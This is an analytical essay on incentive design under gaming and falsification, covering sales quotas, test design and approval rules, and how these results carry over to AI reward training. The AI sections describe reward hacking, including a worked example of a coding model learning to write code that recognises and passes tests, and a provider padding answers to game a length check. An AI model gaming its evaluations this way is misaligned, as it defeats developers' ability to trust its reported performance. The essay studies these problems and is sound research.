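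Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, looked for this behaviour in the sales of US manufacturing firms from 1985 to 1992. After accounting for the ordinary business cycle, sales were higher at the end of a firm's fiscal year and lower at the beginning than in the middle. Prices also varied with the fiscal year. This is consistent with salespeople and executives pulling deals forward to meet annual targets, but they may also have worked harder as the deadline approached. It is hard to separate the two explanations using firm-level sales, and a peak in sales doesn't show how much money the firms lost.

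*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) uses data on individual deals at a large software vendor. The dataset covers nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average deal of about $350,000 (Kwak, 2014, *The Cost of Comp Plans*). For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later, and estimated the extra discount the salesperson gave to close it in the quarter that paid them more. These discounts cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue. Larkin's robustness checks indicate that price discrimination by the vendor doesn't explain the result.

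Salespeople were willing to discount because of the commission scale. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013) describes a typical software scheme that pays 5% on quarterly sales of $500,000, 8% on $1 million and up to 25% on $8 million. If the rate steps up at these levels and applies to the whole quarter's sales, two $550,000 deals earn the salesperson $55,000 in separate quarters and $88,000 in the same quarter. If the salesperson gives a $25,000 discount to bring the second deal forward, the quarter's sales stay above $1 million and the commission falls by only $2,000, to $86,000. The firm loses the $25,000 and pays $31,000 more in commission than if the deals had closed in separate quarters.

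If the salesperson moved the deal without changing the price, the firm would lose little except the extra commission. Larkin's 6–8% estimate is of lost revenue, which the model of shifted output leaves out because it holds total output fixed. Most of this loss is a transfer to customers, who paid less for the same software. Larkin also studied an accelerating commission, so the estimate doesn't show what a single pass mark would cost.

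These losses don't prove that the incentive scheme was a mistake. Kwak suggests that it may make salespeople work hard enough to pay for the discounts. In a 2008 study of lump-sum bonuses, which are closer to a pass mark, Steenburgh found that they led salespeople mainly to work harder rather than to shift orders.

Quotas can affect staffing and target-setting as well as the timing of sales. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, studied sales managers at 244 firms who had their own quotas. Managers close to a quota had a personal reason to keep poor performers and lower those workers' targets. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13–15% of quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers. Firms may therefore keep people they would otherwise have replaced, and could lose sales well after the quarter ends.

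In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce and colleagues randomised whether 294 car dealerships received sales bonuses in advance, with repayment if they missed their targets, or afterwards. The bonuses were worth the same, but paying in advance reduced sales by an estimated 5%, or $45 million in revenue over four months. They attribute at least part of this drop to stronger incentives for gaming. The experiment didn't test linear pay, so it doesn't show whether that would have done better than either bonus scheme.

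### When a threshold survives gambling

Suppose output can't fall below zero and the overseer pays a bonus B for reaching a cutoff k. An agent with output x below k can use a fair gamble to reach the cutoff with probability x/k, so the gamble has to cost the agent at least Bx/k to deter it. At 90% of the cutoff, that is 90% of the bonus, so a small penalty for taking risks would not stop the agent from gambling.

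The threshold still works if the agent has no output between zero and the cutoff to gamble with. When a job either succeeds completely or produces nothing, a bonus for success is already linear in output, and an agent that has failed has nothing to gamble. For the same reason, a bonus for an output of 1 or more still worked in the three-output example when the agent could gamble, although it was an expensive rule.

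If intermediate outputs are possible, the overseer has to rely on limits on the risks the agent can choose, as in Palomino and Prat's model. The overseer needs a cutoff that the agent is most likely to pass by working in a way the overseer is willing to pay for, and that an idle agent would pass much less often, whatever risk it takes. Hiding interim results from the agent isn't enough if it can still choose its gamble freely in advance. Restrictions on a fund manager's trades or a salesperson's discounts are more likely to work because they rule out the gambles and price cuts that get an agent over the cutoff.

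## Tests whose input the agent can falsify

An agent who falsifies changes only what the overseer's test measures. Some carmakers, for example, installed "defeat devices" that cut a vehicle's emissions during official tests but not on the road. By contrast, a salesperson who gives a discount to reach a quota has still made a real sale. Economists usually model falsification with approval as the reward instead of money. The agent wants approval whatever its quality, and the overseer wants to approve only good agents.

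### Approving some agents who admit they are bad

Suppose half of all agents are good and half are bad. The overseer gains 1 from approving a good agent and loses 1 from approving a bad one. Approval is worth 1 to every agent, and a bad agent loses 0.6 by posing as good. An overseer who could see true quality would get 0.5 on average. If the overseer relies on a plain pass-or-fail test, a bad agent gains 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 by posing as good, so every bad agent does. The overseer then approves everyone and gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average.

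Now suppose the overseer also approves 40% of the agents who test as bad. A bad agent then expects 0.4 whether or not it falsifies, so it no longer has a reason to falsify. The overseer gets 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

*Test Design under Falsification* (Skreta and Perez-Richet, 2021) shows that with two levels of quality and hidden falsification, the gap between the approval rates for good and bad test results can't exceed the cost of falsification. The overseer can also produce a gap of 0.6 by rejecting everyone who tests as bad and 40% of those who test as good. This too gives it a payoff of 0.3 when half the agents are good. If only 40% are good, rejecting some good agents yields 0.24 and approving some bad ones yields 0.16. If 60% are good, the payoffs are 0.36 for rejecting some good agents and 0.44 for approving some bad ones.

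Approving agents known to be bad requires a promise that the overseer would rather break once it has seen the results. A coarse signal removes the need for that promise. Suppose an independent tester passes everyone who tests as good and a random 40% of the rest, and reports only "pass" or "fail". Five in seven of those who pass are good, so the overseer is willing to approve them all. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022), the published version of the same paper, proves that an overseer who can commit to such a test gains nothing more by also committing to an approval rule.

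The overseer needs to know roughly what falsification costs. If the true cost is 0.5 rather than 0.6, approving 40% of bad agents is too few, so every bad agent falsifies and the overseer's payoff drops to zero. Approving 50% would give the overseer a payoff of 0.25 at either cost. Approving slightly too many bad agents is therefore safer than approving slightly too few.

### A stricter standard that good agents cheat to meet

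With more than two levels of quality, the overseer can sometimes do better by letting good agents falsify. In an example from Skreta and Perez-Richet, an agent's quality is −3, 1 or 3, which is also what approving the agent is worth to the overseer. Half of all agents are of the worst type. Approval is worth 1 to the agent, and changing measured quality by one unit costs the agent 0.2. If the pass mark is 1, the worst agents falsify from −3 to 1 at a cost of 0.8, and everyone passes. If the pass mark is 3, falsifying would cost the worst agents 1.2, which is more than approval is worth to them, so they don't falsify. The middle agents falsify from 1 to 3 at a cost of 0.4. The test then passes exactly the agents the overseer wants to approve, although its pass mark is stricter than the overseer's real standard.

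Perez-Richet and Skreta find the optimal test when quality is continuous and falsification is covert, meaning that the overseer never learns how much of it took place. Let s be true quality, measured as the overseer's gain from approval, so that the overseer wants to approve when s is at least zero. Falsifying from s to t costs γc(t|s), where γ sets the general level of costs. The optimal test has a standard ŝ above zero and a top approval probability p. An agent with measured quality of ŝ or more gets approval with probability p. An agent who measures s, below the standard, gets it with probability

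max{p − γc(ŝ|s), 0}.

An agent below the standard with a positive chance of approval is therefore indifferent between honesty and falsifying up to ŝ. The model assumes that indifferent agents do what suits the overseer, so the good ones falsify and the bad ones don't. The overseer can avoid relying on this assumption for good agents by lowering the approval probability for measurements between zero and ŝ. Good agents then strictly prefer to falsify, and the outcome is unchanged.

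In one of their examples, quality is spread evenly between −3 and 2, and raising measured quality by d costs γd/(1 + d). The table gives the overseer's payoff, calculated from their formulas. With full information, the payoff would be 0.40.

| Cost level γ | Pass mark at the real standard, 0 | Best plain pass mark | Optimal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 (mark at 1) | 0.40 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 0.22 (mark at 2) | 0.39 |
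| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

When the cost of falsification is high, the overseer only needs a stricter pass mark. At γ = 2, reaching a mark of 1 would cost agents with quality just below zero slightly more than 1, while good agents can reach it at a lower cost.

At γ = 1.3, even a pass mark at the highest possible quality doesn't deter agents with quality between −1.33 and 0 from falsifying their results. The overseer has to sometimes approve their honest results, though never with a probability above 13%. This raises the overseer's payoff from 0.22 to 0.39. At γ = 1, if results at the standard were always approved, even the worst agents would falsify theirs to reach it, so the optimal test also rejects good agents 20% of the time.

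The overseer's best test can be a heavy burden on good agents. At γ = 1.5, the overseer gets its full-information payoff, but falsification uses up an average of 0.27 per agent, out of approvals worth 0.40. The 2021 version also derives the best test that gives no agent a reason to falsify. Agents strictly prefer that test, but the overseer does worse under it.

The result requires two conditions on the cost of falsification. One large falsification must cost no more than the same change made in several steps, which rules out, for instance, a cost equal to the square of the change. Falsifying from the real standard to the top of the scale must also cost at least as much as falsifying to the bottom, or else cost more than approval is worth. Perez-Richet and Skreta suggest stricter emissions standards as a practical use of the result. Regulators would find this awkward, because it depends on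 compliant carmakers cheating and noncompliant ones finding cheating too expensive.

### Why detection calls for more grades

If falsification is covert, two signal values are always enough. More signal values help when the overseer can detect how much the agent falsifies. For example, a manufacturer may submit many products for testing, and an unusual number of high grades would reveal falsification without showing which products it affects. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta 2018), an early version of the paper, studies this case with good and bad products. It assumes that the overseer can't commit to rejecting every product when it detects falsification. An overseer that could would get its full-information payoff.

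Suppose 30 of a manufacturer's 100 products are good and falsification is free. As before, the overseer gains 1 from approving a good product and loses 1 from approving a bad one. With an accurate pass-or-fail test, the manufacturer falsifies the input so that 30 of its 70 bad products pass. Exactly half of the 60 products that pass are good, so the overseer is just willing to approve them and gains nothing. If the manufacturer falsified any more, the overseer would reject every product. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the overseer's payoff is zero under every two-grade test.

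Adding a third grade changes the manufacturer's incentives. Suppose two thirds of good products get the top grade and the rest get a middle grade, while one seventh of bad products get the middle grade and the rest fail. If the manufacturer is honest, 20 good products get the top grade, and 10 good and 10 bad ones get the middle grade. The overseer is just willing to approve products with the middle grade, so the manufacturer gets 40 approvals.

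Any falsification adds more bad products than good ones to the middle grade, so the overseer stops approving that grade and approves only the top one. The manufacturer can again pass off 30 bad products as good, but only two thirds of the 60 that test as good get the top grade, so it gets 40 approvals. Falsification gains it nothing, so it may as well be honest. The overseer then approves 30 good products and 10 bad ones, for a gain of 20.

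A tester could produce these grades by sending a random two thirds of products to an accurate test and the rest to a lenient one, which passes every good product and three in seven bad ones. If the overseer detected falsification, it would disregard passes from the lenient test.

| Test | Good products approved | Bad products approved | Overseer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two grades, accurate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
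| Three grades | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Optimal test | 30 | 7 | 23 |
| Full information | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The optimal test has one failing grade, which only bad products receive, and a continuum of passing grades. Each additional falsified product makes the overseer stop approving a few more of the lowest passing grades. If the test instead had a single middle grade, a manufacturer who falsified at all would lose approval for every product with that grade, and could then falsify much more without further loss. The optimal distribution of grades makes the manufacturer indifferent between honesty and any amount of falsification that still leaves it some approvals.

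This test always gives the overseer at least half the payoff it would get with full information, even when falsification is free. In a numerical analysis in the 2022 paper, Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the three-grade test delivers at least 80% of the optimal test's value. It delivers 87% in the example above.

Detection also helps when quality is continuous. Perez-Richet and Skreta construct a three-grade test for this case. It still relies on good agents to falsify up to the top grade, and the threat of devaluing the middle grade deters bad agents. In the earlier example with γ = 1, the test can bring the overseer's payoff arbitrarily close to 0.37, compared with 0.31 under covert falsification. If falsification were free, the limit would be 0.27, compared with zero. These results assume that the overseer detects the amount of falsification perfectly and that agents can only falsify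 upwards. Perez-Richet and Skreta expect devaluation to work with imperfect detection too, but they don't model that case.

### When extra grades invite lies

In other settings, a third grade would make the report less credible. Li and Xu, in *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, study a party who commissions a test, is the only one to see the result, and can report any result without penalty. Their examples include a chief executive who commissions a consultant's report to persuade the board to back a business plan. The plan goes ahead only if the chief executive proposes it and the board accepts. The chief executive is the agent here because she can influence the signal, and the board is the overseer.

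Li and Xu prove that the chief executive never needs a test with more than two results. If two results both led her to propose the plan, she would always report the more persuasive one, so the board would learn nothing from the difference. Results that lead her to drop the plan can share one label because the outcome is the same for all of them.

Suppose profit is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1. The chief executive's payoff is the profit, but the board has other uses for the money and accepts a plan only if it expects a profit of at least 0.6. If the chief executive learned the exact profit, she would propose every plan that makes money. Those plans earn 0.5 on average, so the board would refuse them all. If the test shows only whether profit exceeds 0.2, plans that pass earn 0.6 on average, and the board accepts them. The chief executive's report is credible because, without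 knowing the exact profit, she expects a loss of 0.4 when a plan fails and has no reason to report a pass.

This pass mark is best for the chief executive, giving her 0.24 on average, but it leaves the board no better off than if it had rejected every plan. The board would prefer a mark of 0.6, which would give it 0.04, as much as if it could see the profit directly. The chief executive would still report honestly, because a plan that failed the test would still lose 0.2 on average. A two-valued test can therefore serve either party, depending on who sets the pass mark.

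Li and Xu show that a single pass mark is optimal for the tester whenever both parties prefer higher values, even if the tester doesn't know how demanding the other party is. If the two parties rank projects in opposite orders, the best test may single out projects in the middle of the range or at both ends. They also find that the tester can benefit from a lower payoff when projects that should fail go ahead, because this makes a reported pass more believable.

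Li and Xu reach a different conclusion from Perez-Richet and Skreta because the chief executive loses money on a bad plan. A carmaker gains from approval however much its cars pollute, so a bad result gives it no reason to be honest. The overseer has to rely on the cost of falsification to deter the carmaker, or devalue grades. Devaluing grades works only if the overseer can see how much the carmaker falsifies and the test has a middle grade to devalue. When falsification is hidden, an overseer who faces such an agent does best with a two-value test that has a stricter standard and, if falsification costs little, some random approvals or rejections.

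### Giving manipulable data less weight

Many decisions, such as how much to lend, are a matter of degree. Perez-Richet and Skreta contrast their model with work by Frankel and Kartik and by Ball, in *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2021), on overseers who want to match such a decision to an agent's quality as closely as possible. In these models, agents differ in how easily they can game the measure, and the overseer doesn't know who is good at it. A high score may therefore show skill at gaming instead of quality, and the overseer can't correct for this by subtracting the same amount from every score, as it could if all agents were equally good at gaming.

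A small model shows why the overseer should respond less to such data. Let the measure be x = q + m, where q is quality and m is manipulation, and let the overseer's decision rise by β for each unit of x. The agent wants a high decision and pays m²/(2k) to manipulate, where k is its gaming ability, so it chooses m = βk. Suppose q and k are independent and each has a variance of 1. Once the overseer has corrected for average manipulation, its mean squared error is

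(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from responding too little to quality, and the second is the error from differences in gaming. With β = 1, the error is 1, the same as if the overseer ignored the data. The best weight is about 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.289.

The overseer has to commit to the weight of 0.59. Once agents have manipulated only as much as that weight warrants, the data are good enough to justify a weight of 0.74. If agents expect the overseer to raise the weight, they manipulate more, and the result is an equilibrium with a weight of 0.68 and an error of 0.318. When there are several measures, a coarser signal can again help the overseer, because an overseer who sees only a combined score can't go back on its commitment by restoring the weight on one component.

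Random approvals have a similar effect when the overseer can only approve or reject. In the first example, approving 40% of the agents who admitted to being bad reduced the reward for testing as good from 1 to 0.6. Putting less weight on the measure is more natural when decisions can vary by degree and agents differ in how well they can game it.

### Agents who can stay away

An overseer can also try to deter bad agents from applying. Suppose a trial costs a developer 1 and approval is worth 50. If an ineffective product passes 5% of the time by luck, its developer expects to receive 2.5 from a trial that costs 1, and so applies. The developer stays away only if the chance of a lucky pass is below 2%. *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) describes Tetenov (2016) as tying the test's threshold to the cost of the trial and the value of approval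 in this way.

Bates and co-authors (2022) replaced the fixed prize with a menu of rewards that vary with the data. They require that an ineffective product earn, on average, no more than the trial costs. Each reward divided by that cost is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the product doesn't work. A two-valued reward can meet this requirement. For example, if an ineffective product passes 2% of the time, paying 50 times the trial's cost for a pass and nothing for a fail meets it exactly.

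Ramdas asks how to make developers honest about the size of the effect as well. Paying according to the likelihood ratio for the claimed effect deters ineffective products if the overseer knows how noisy the data are, but it rewards exaggeration. If the true effect is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a developer who claims 1 can expect to be paid 2.7 times the cost of the trial, and one who claims 2 can expect 7.4 times. Ramdas instead bases the reward on how close the result is to the claimed effect, compared with how close it is to zero. If the data are normally distributed, the developer then does best by claiming the true effect, however noisy the data are.

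These contracts assume that the overseer can verify the experiment, and Ramdas calls strategic manipulation of data "arguably impossible to handle". In the trial example, a developer who could fabricate a pass for less than 49 would still apply with an ineffective product, however strict the pass mark. To deter such developers, the overseer would have to cap the reward at the combined cost of running the trial and falsifying its result.

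## What carries over from paid agents to trained AI systems

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a person or program scores the model's answers and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score resembles pay, and economists and computer scientists have treated it that way. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) with treating the reward as a contract and explaining reward hacking as the result of an incomplete one. In reward hacking, a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. However, a score differs from a wage in ways that matter for coarse signals.

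| | Paid agent | Model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a reward | Reduces what the overseer keeps | None |
| Lowest possible reward | Usually zero | No floor |
| Refusing the job | Possible | Does not arise |
| Cost of effort | The agent bears it | None, unless the developer penalises length or computing time |
| How behaviour changes | The agent works out its best reply | The algorithm reinforces what scored well |
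| Cost of evidence | Audits and inspections | Labels, test suites and human review |
| Influence on the signal | Gambling and falsification | Answers that suit the test and not the task |

### Scores are free, but evidence is not

Limited liability has no counterpart in training, because a bonus for one kind of answer is equivalent to a fine for the other. Suppose a model gives one kind of answer, which scores r₁, with probability p, and otherwise gives another kind, which scores r₂. Its average score is pr₁ + (1 − p)r₂, which rises with p at the rate r₁ − r₂. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change this rate, so scores of 1 and 0 train the model in the same direction, and equally strongly, as scores of 0 and −1. Constants do matter if the model can affect how many rewards it gets. For instance, an extra point for every step favours longer attempts.

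In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) assume that rewards are free and unbounded. They show that an overseer of several AI agents could then bring about any outcome, provided the agents hold distinct beliefs about one another. They call this a benchmark, and it is far from the case where an overseer has to leave an idle agent a rent.

A trainer has no rent to save, so the main argument for paying only for the most telling result disappears. A coarse score also separates good behaviour from bad less clearly, so the trainer needs more data. In the grades example, the clearest score is one minus the likelihood ratio, shown in the last column of the grades table. A trainer who scores only "A or not" needs about 2.4 times as many answers to distinguish work from shirking as well as that score does. With the pass mark at B, the trainer needs only 7% more.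 So a pass mark can be nearly as good as a full set of grades in training, but the best place for it differs from the one that minimises pay.

Evidence still costs money. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that if a developer conveys its preferences in a k-bit message, the resulting reward can't contain more than k bits of information about them. A pass-or-fail label carries at most one bit, so 10,000 labels on answers picked at random supply at most 10,000 bits. Grades on an eight-point scale could supply three times as much. Whether pass-or-fail labels are better value depends on what the developer is paying for. If a reviewer has already spent an hour reading an answer, a finer grade adds almost nothing to the cost, whereas extra categories do add to the cost in Li and Yang's model.

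### Drift without a plan

A model in training can come to behave like an agent who works out its best reply, even if the model never calculates one. Say a coding model tries to fix a bug 99% of the time, and 40% of those attempts pass the tests. The other 1% of the time, it writes code that recognises the tests and always passes. The developer keeps the answers that pass and trains the model to produce more like them. Tampering accounts for 1% of all answers but 2.5% of those that pass. If the model copies that mix and the two pass rates stay the same, each round multiplies the odds of tampering by 1/0.4 = 2.5. After five rounds the model tampers about half the time, and after ten rounds 99% of the time.

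The 0.4 is a likelihood ratio, the same quantity that determined the size of a paid agent's bonus. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, the odds of tampering would grow by only 11% per round. Tampering therefore spreads fastest on tasks the model can't yet do.

Developers often restrain this drift by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If training maximises the average score minus β times the divergence from the original model, the odds of tampering in this example become exp(0.6/β) times their starting value. The model then tampers about 3% of the time at β = 0.5 and about 80% at β = 0.1. The penalty also holds back honest improvement. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* builds a related restraint, entropy regularisation, into the model's best response.

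Two of the economic results apply differently to trained models. The agent who designed its own signal profited because the overseer raised the bonus to offset the noise. A model in training gains nothing when a developer scales up its scores, so this incentive for noisy tests does not carry over. Falsification carries over better, but what the economic models call its cost has to be interpreted differently. An economic agent can falsify without ever having done so before, whereas training can reinforce tampering only after the model has tried it. An important part of the cost is therefore how unlikely the model is to discover how to tamper, and a model that can reason about how its tests work is much more likely to do so.

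Bergemann and colleagues discuss what it means to say that a trained AI system has preferences. Preferences can be read literally, as the rewards the system pursues, or as shorthand for behaviour coherent enough that the system seems to be maximising something. The second reading is enough for most of what follows, though the coherence of any given model has to be tested empirically.

### When a simpler reward cannot mislead

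In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) ask how far a reward can depart from the developer's real aim before it becomes dangerous to optimise. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the reward used in training, across a set of policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. The proxy is hackable if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward.

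Consider three policies for handling a bug report, each of which always gives the same response.

| Response | True reward | Pass-or-fail test | Detailed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial fix | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Full fix | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

The pass-or-fail test is unhackable over these three policies, because its score rises only when the agent moves from no fix to one of the two fixes, and either move also raises the true reward. The test gives both fixes the same score. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy a simplification, because it equates some policies that differ in true reward but doesn't reverse the order of any. The detailed score is hackable, since it ranks the partial fix above the full one. A coarse reward can therefore be safer than a detailed one if the extra detail ranks policies wrongly.

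This safety disappears when the model can choose its responses at random. Suppose it gives no fix 10% of the time, a partial fix 10% and a full fix 80%. It passes the test 90% of the time, and its true reward averages 0.86. If the shares change to 9%, 16% and 75%, it passes 91% of the time, but its average true reward falls to 0.846. The proxy rises because the model fails less often. The true reward falls because the model also gives partial fixes in place of some full ones, and the loss from that change, which the test doesn't detect, outweighs the gain from fewer failures.

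Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every proxy. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant across policies. The reason is that average reward is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ F_π(s, a) · R(s, a),

where F_π(s, a) is how often policy π takes action a in situation s, with later occurrences discounted, and R(s, a) is the reward for doing so. Both averages are thus linear in the same frequencies. Two linear functions that don't rise in exactly the same direction always leave some direction in which one rises and the other falls. The result also holds in a small neighbourhood of a policy that already randomises over everything, so starting from a good model does not avoid it.

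The theorem shows that a harmful path exists, but not that training will take it. In the example, the test gives full and partial fixes the same score, so reinforcing every pass does not by itself push the agent from full fixes to partial ones. That shift would require some further pressure, such as a penalty for long answers. *Correlated Proxies* offers a definition of hacking that is closer to what happens in practice. The proxy correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, and hacking occurs when optimisation breaks that correlation.

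For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that some pair of rewards is always unhackable without being equivalent, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. Whether a particular true reward has a useful simplification depends on how the policies differ. Suppose the middle policy, instead of making partial fixes, gave a full fix half the time and no fix otherwise. Any proxy would then score it halfway between the other two. A proxy that gave it the same score as the full fix would have to give all three policies the same score, and so could not favor any of them.

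The developer also has to know which policies are in the set, and a list of the model's behaviours before training does not guarantee how it will behave afterwards. The model might discover a fourth response, with a true reward of −0.5, in which it writes code that recognises the tests and breaks the product. The pass-or-fail test would then be hackable, because moving from no fix to this response raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward.

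A reward with only two values can still be accurate on average. Suppose the test checks one randomly chosen requirement, and a partial fix meets 60% of them. The three policies then pass 0%, 60% and 100% of the time, so the average two-valued reward equals the true reward for every mixture of them. This is the same lottery that reproduced a detailed payment rule for a risk-neutral agent. It makes the scores noisier, so the trainer needs more data.

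### Quality that nobody scores

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, claim a more general result, that any optimised agent will neglect whatever its evaluation leaves out. They adapt the multitask model of Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in which workers shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. Output has N dimensions of quality, of which the overseer scores only K. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among them. Effort eᵢ produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns, and the overseer values each unit of it at wᵢ. The agent behaves as if the values were

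λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a scored dimension, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unscored one,

where rᵢ is the weight in the score and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the score drives the agent's behaviour instead of the overseer's own values.

If a task has two equally valuable dimensions, passing the tests and writing readable code, and quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it, the best division of effort is half and half. If only the tests count towards the score, with a weight of 1, an agent with λ = 0.5 puts 80% of its effort into them, and total value falls by 5%. With λ = 0.9, it puts 99% into them, and value falls by 23%. Wang and Huang prove more generally that unscored dimensions never get more effort than they should, and always get less when every dimension receives some effort.

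Wang and Huang present this distortion as a consequence of K being smaller than N, on axioms that nobody in the field should want to deny. But the distortion comes from the assumption that the reward gives unscored dimensions no weight at all. A single score can weight every dimension correctly. If it were the overseer's own valuation, K would be 1 and the agent would divide its effort perfectly. In reply to a related objection, Wang and Huang say that a single score leaves the agent free in every direction except one. That freedom is harmless if the one direction is the right one, and the theorem by Skalse and colleagues has the same exception. The hard part is finding the right weights, and counting dimensions doesn't measure that difficulty.

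The model also leaves out the purpose of training. The agent always spends its whole budget, so when the score has no influence (λ = 0), it does exactly what the overseer wants. Scoring can therefore only make the outcome worse. Developers use scores because an untrained AI system lacks the ability or inclination to do the task, and the gain from fixing that could easily exceed the 5% lost above.

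Wang and Huang's most practical proposal is a distortion index, the agent's effective weight on a dimension divided by the overseer's. Developers could estimate it before deployment and look for neglected dimensions. Ranking dimensions by this index is useful, but the effort each one gets depends on how its index compares with the others, so Wang and Huang are wrong to predict that, when all dimensions have the same production function, a scored dimension gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1. Suppose there are three equally valuable dimensions, with reward weights of 1.2 and 10 on the first two and no score for the third, and let λ be 0.9 and quality again be the square root of effort. The first dimension has an index of 1.18 but gets under 2% of the effort, against an ideal third, because the second gets nearly all of it.

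A second proposition concerns agents that use tools. It assumes that T tools create at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, because pairs of tools interact, and that the evaluation budget grows more slowly than T². These assumptions imply that the share of dimensions the overseer scores falls towards zero. With α = 0.5 and three scored dimensions per tool, coverage is about 92% for 10 tools and 12% for 100. The further claim that distortion must therefore grow doesn't follow, because the earlier proposition shows only that some distortion exists, and most of the new interactions might matter very little. Wang and Huang propose giving the same model more tools and measuring whether unscored quality gets worse, which would be a fair test.

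Wang and Huang label their final claims as conjectures. They expect that below some level of capability an agent only shifts effort towards what the overseer scores, while above it the agent also spends effort on making its output harder to evaluate. Greater capability could then leave the overseer worse off over some range. This fits the falsification models, where easier falsification reduced the value of a test. But the proof depends on how quickly the returns to manipulation grow compared with the returns to honest work, and they have not established that the balance shifts towards manipulation only once.

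### Buying text from an AI provider

In one AI setting, the agent is paid real money, as in the economic models. A customer who buys text from an AI company can't see which model produced it, so the company may be tempted to run a cheaper one. The agent here is the company, not the model, so wages, rents and limited liability apply again.

Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, let the customer start with a coarse check and pay for a detailed inspection only after certain results. An earlier version of the paper, *Clause for Concern*, gives the example of compiling code, which is nearly free, before hiring a programmer to read it. The contract specifies which coarse results lead to inspection and how much the provider is paid in each case. Both parties are risk-neutral.

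Inspection can cost as much as the entire surplus from a task. In one example, a good model costs the provider 1 and produces text worth 2, for a surplus of 1, while a bad model costs nothing and produces nothing of value. The coarse check does not reveal which model the provider used, but an inspection that costs 1 does. To get the good model, the customer has to spend 1 on inspection and pay the provider 1, which together equal the value of the text.

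Finding the best contract is also computationally hard. For a fixed inspection plan, a linear programme gives the payments, as with an ordinary fixed signal, but ten coarse results allow 1,024 plans. Saig and colleagues find fast algorithms when the number of models the provider could use, or the number of evaluation results, is small and fixed. They also find one for when the two evaluations are independent and the customer wants the most expensive model. In that case some optimal contract pays for just one combination of results, so a pass-or-fail bonus is still optimal with a second stage. Outside these cases the problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. In general, even getting within a constant factor of the best contract is NP-hard.

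In the example, the customer could save money by inspecting at random 1% of the time and paying 100 if the inspection finds the good model. The provider's expected pay is still 1, the inspections cost 0.01 on average, and the customer keeps 0.99. The customer can always do better by inspecting less often and paying more, so there is no best contract, much as with the tiny chance of an enormous bonus in Georgiadis and Szentes's model. Saig and colleagues restore an optimum by assuming either that the customer can't commit to a probability of inspection or that an inspection can only reduce the provider's pay.

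The second restriction removes the whole saving in this example. If the customer inspects with probability p, the provider must lose at least 1/p when the inspection finds the bad model, so it must get at least 1/p whenever there is no inspection. The customer's total cost is then 1/p + p, which is lowest at p = 1, when the customer always inspects. However, Saig and colleagues find other cases where random inspection helps under each restriction.

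The paper also calculates contracts from benchmark data. The first set covers 805 prompts answered by three older OpenAI models. The coarse check is whether an answer exceeds 250 characters, and in the inspection a human reviewer compares the answer with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the customer pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it. The customer inspects short answers and pays $0.47 if the reviewer prefers them to the reference. Assuming a preferred answer is worth $2, the customer gains $1.00 per task, 14% more than under the best contract without adaptive inspection.

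No provider has faced this contract, and in the calculation the provider chooses only which model to run. A real provider could also pad its answers. It would gain by lengthening any short answer with less than about a 6% chance of winning the comparison (0.03/0.47 ≈ 0.06). A length check is cheap to run, but length is also about the easiest signal for a provider to change.

The second set uses 500 software bugs and six OpenAI models, of which GPT-5 is the strongest. The customer runs two tests and can then pay for eight more. When testing is cheap, the best contract has the customer buy the extra tests after two passes. As the price rises, the customer instead buys them after two failures, and then not at all. The switch from passes to failures makes sense if the strong model passes most tests, because two failures are then rarer than two passes, so the customer buys extra tests less often.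 Saig and colleagues treat test results as independent draws in the main version, but simple policies remained optimal when they added some correlation.

### Do these models tell us anything about AI risk?

The economist Robin Hanson used the principal-agent literature to argue against a scenario from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what people want, and some systems come to seek influence for its own sake. Hanson took this to imply enormous agency rents, and pointed out that economists have studied agency failures for decades without finding that smarter agents ruin the people who hire them.

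Christiano answered that his scenario needs only ordinary rents. AI systems would collectively grow rich from them, and the damage would come later, when people had lost much of their share of influence over the future or came into conflict with the systems. A principal-agent model covers what the agent earns from a task but not what it does with those earnings afterwards, so modest rents are compatible with either man's view.

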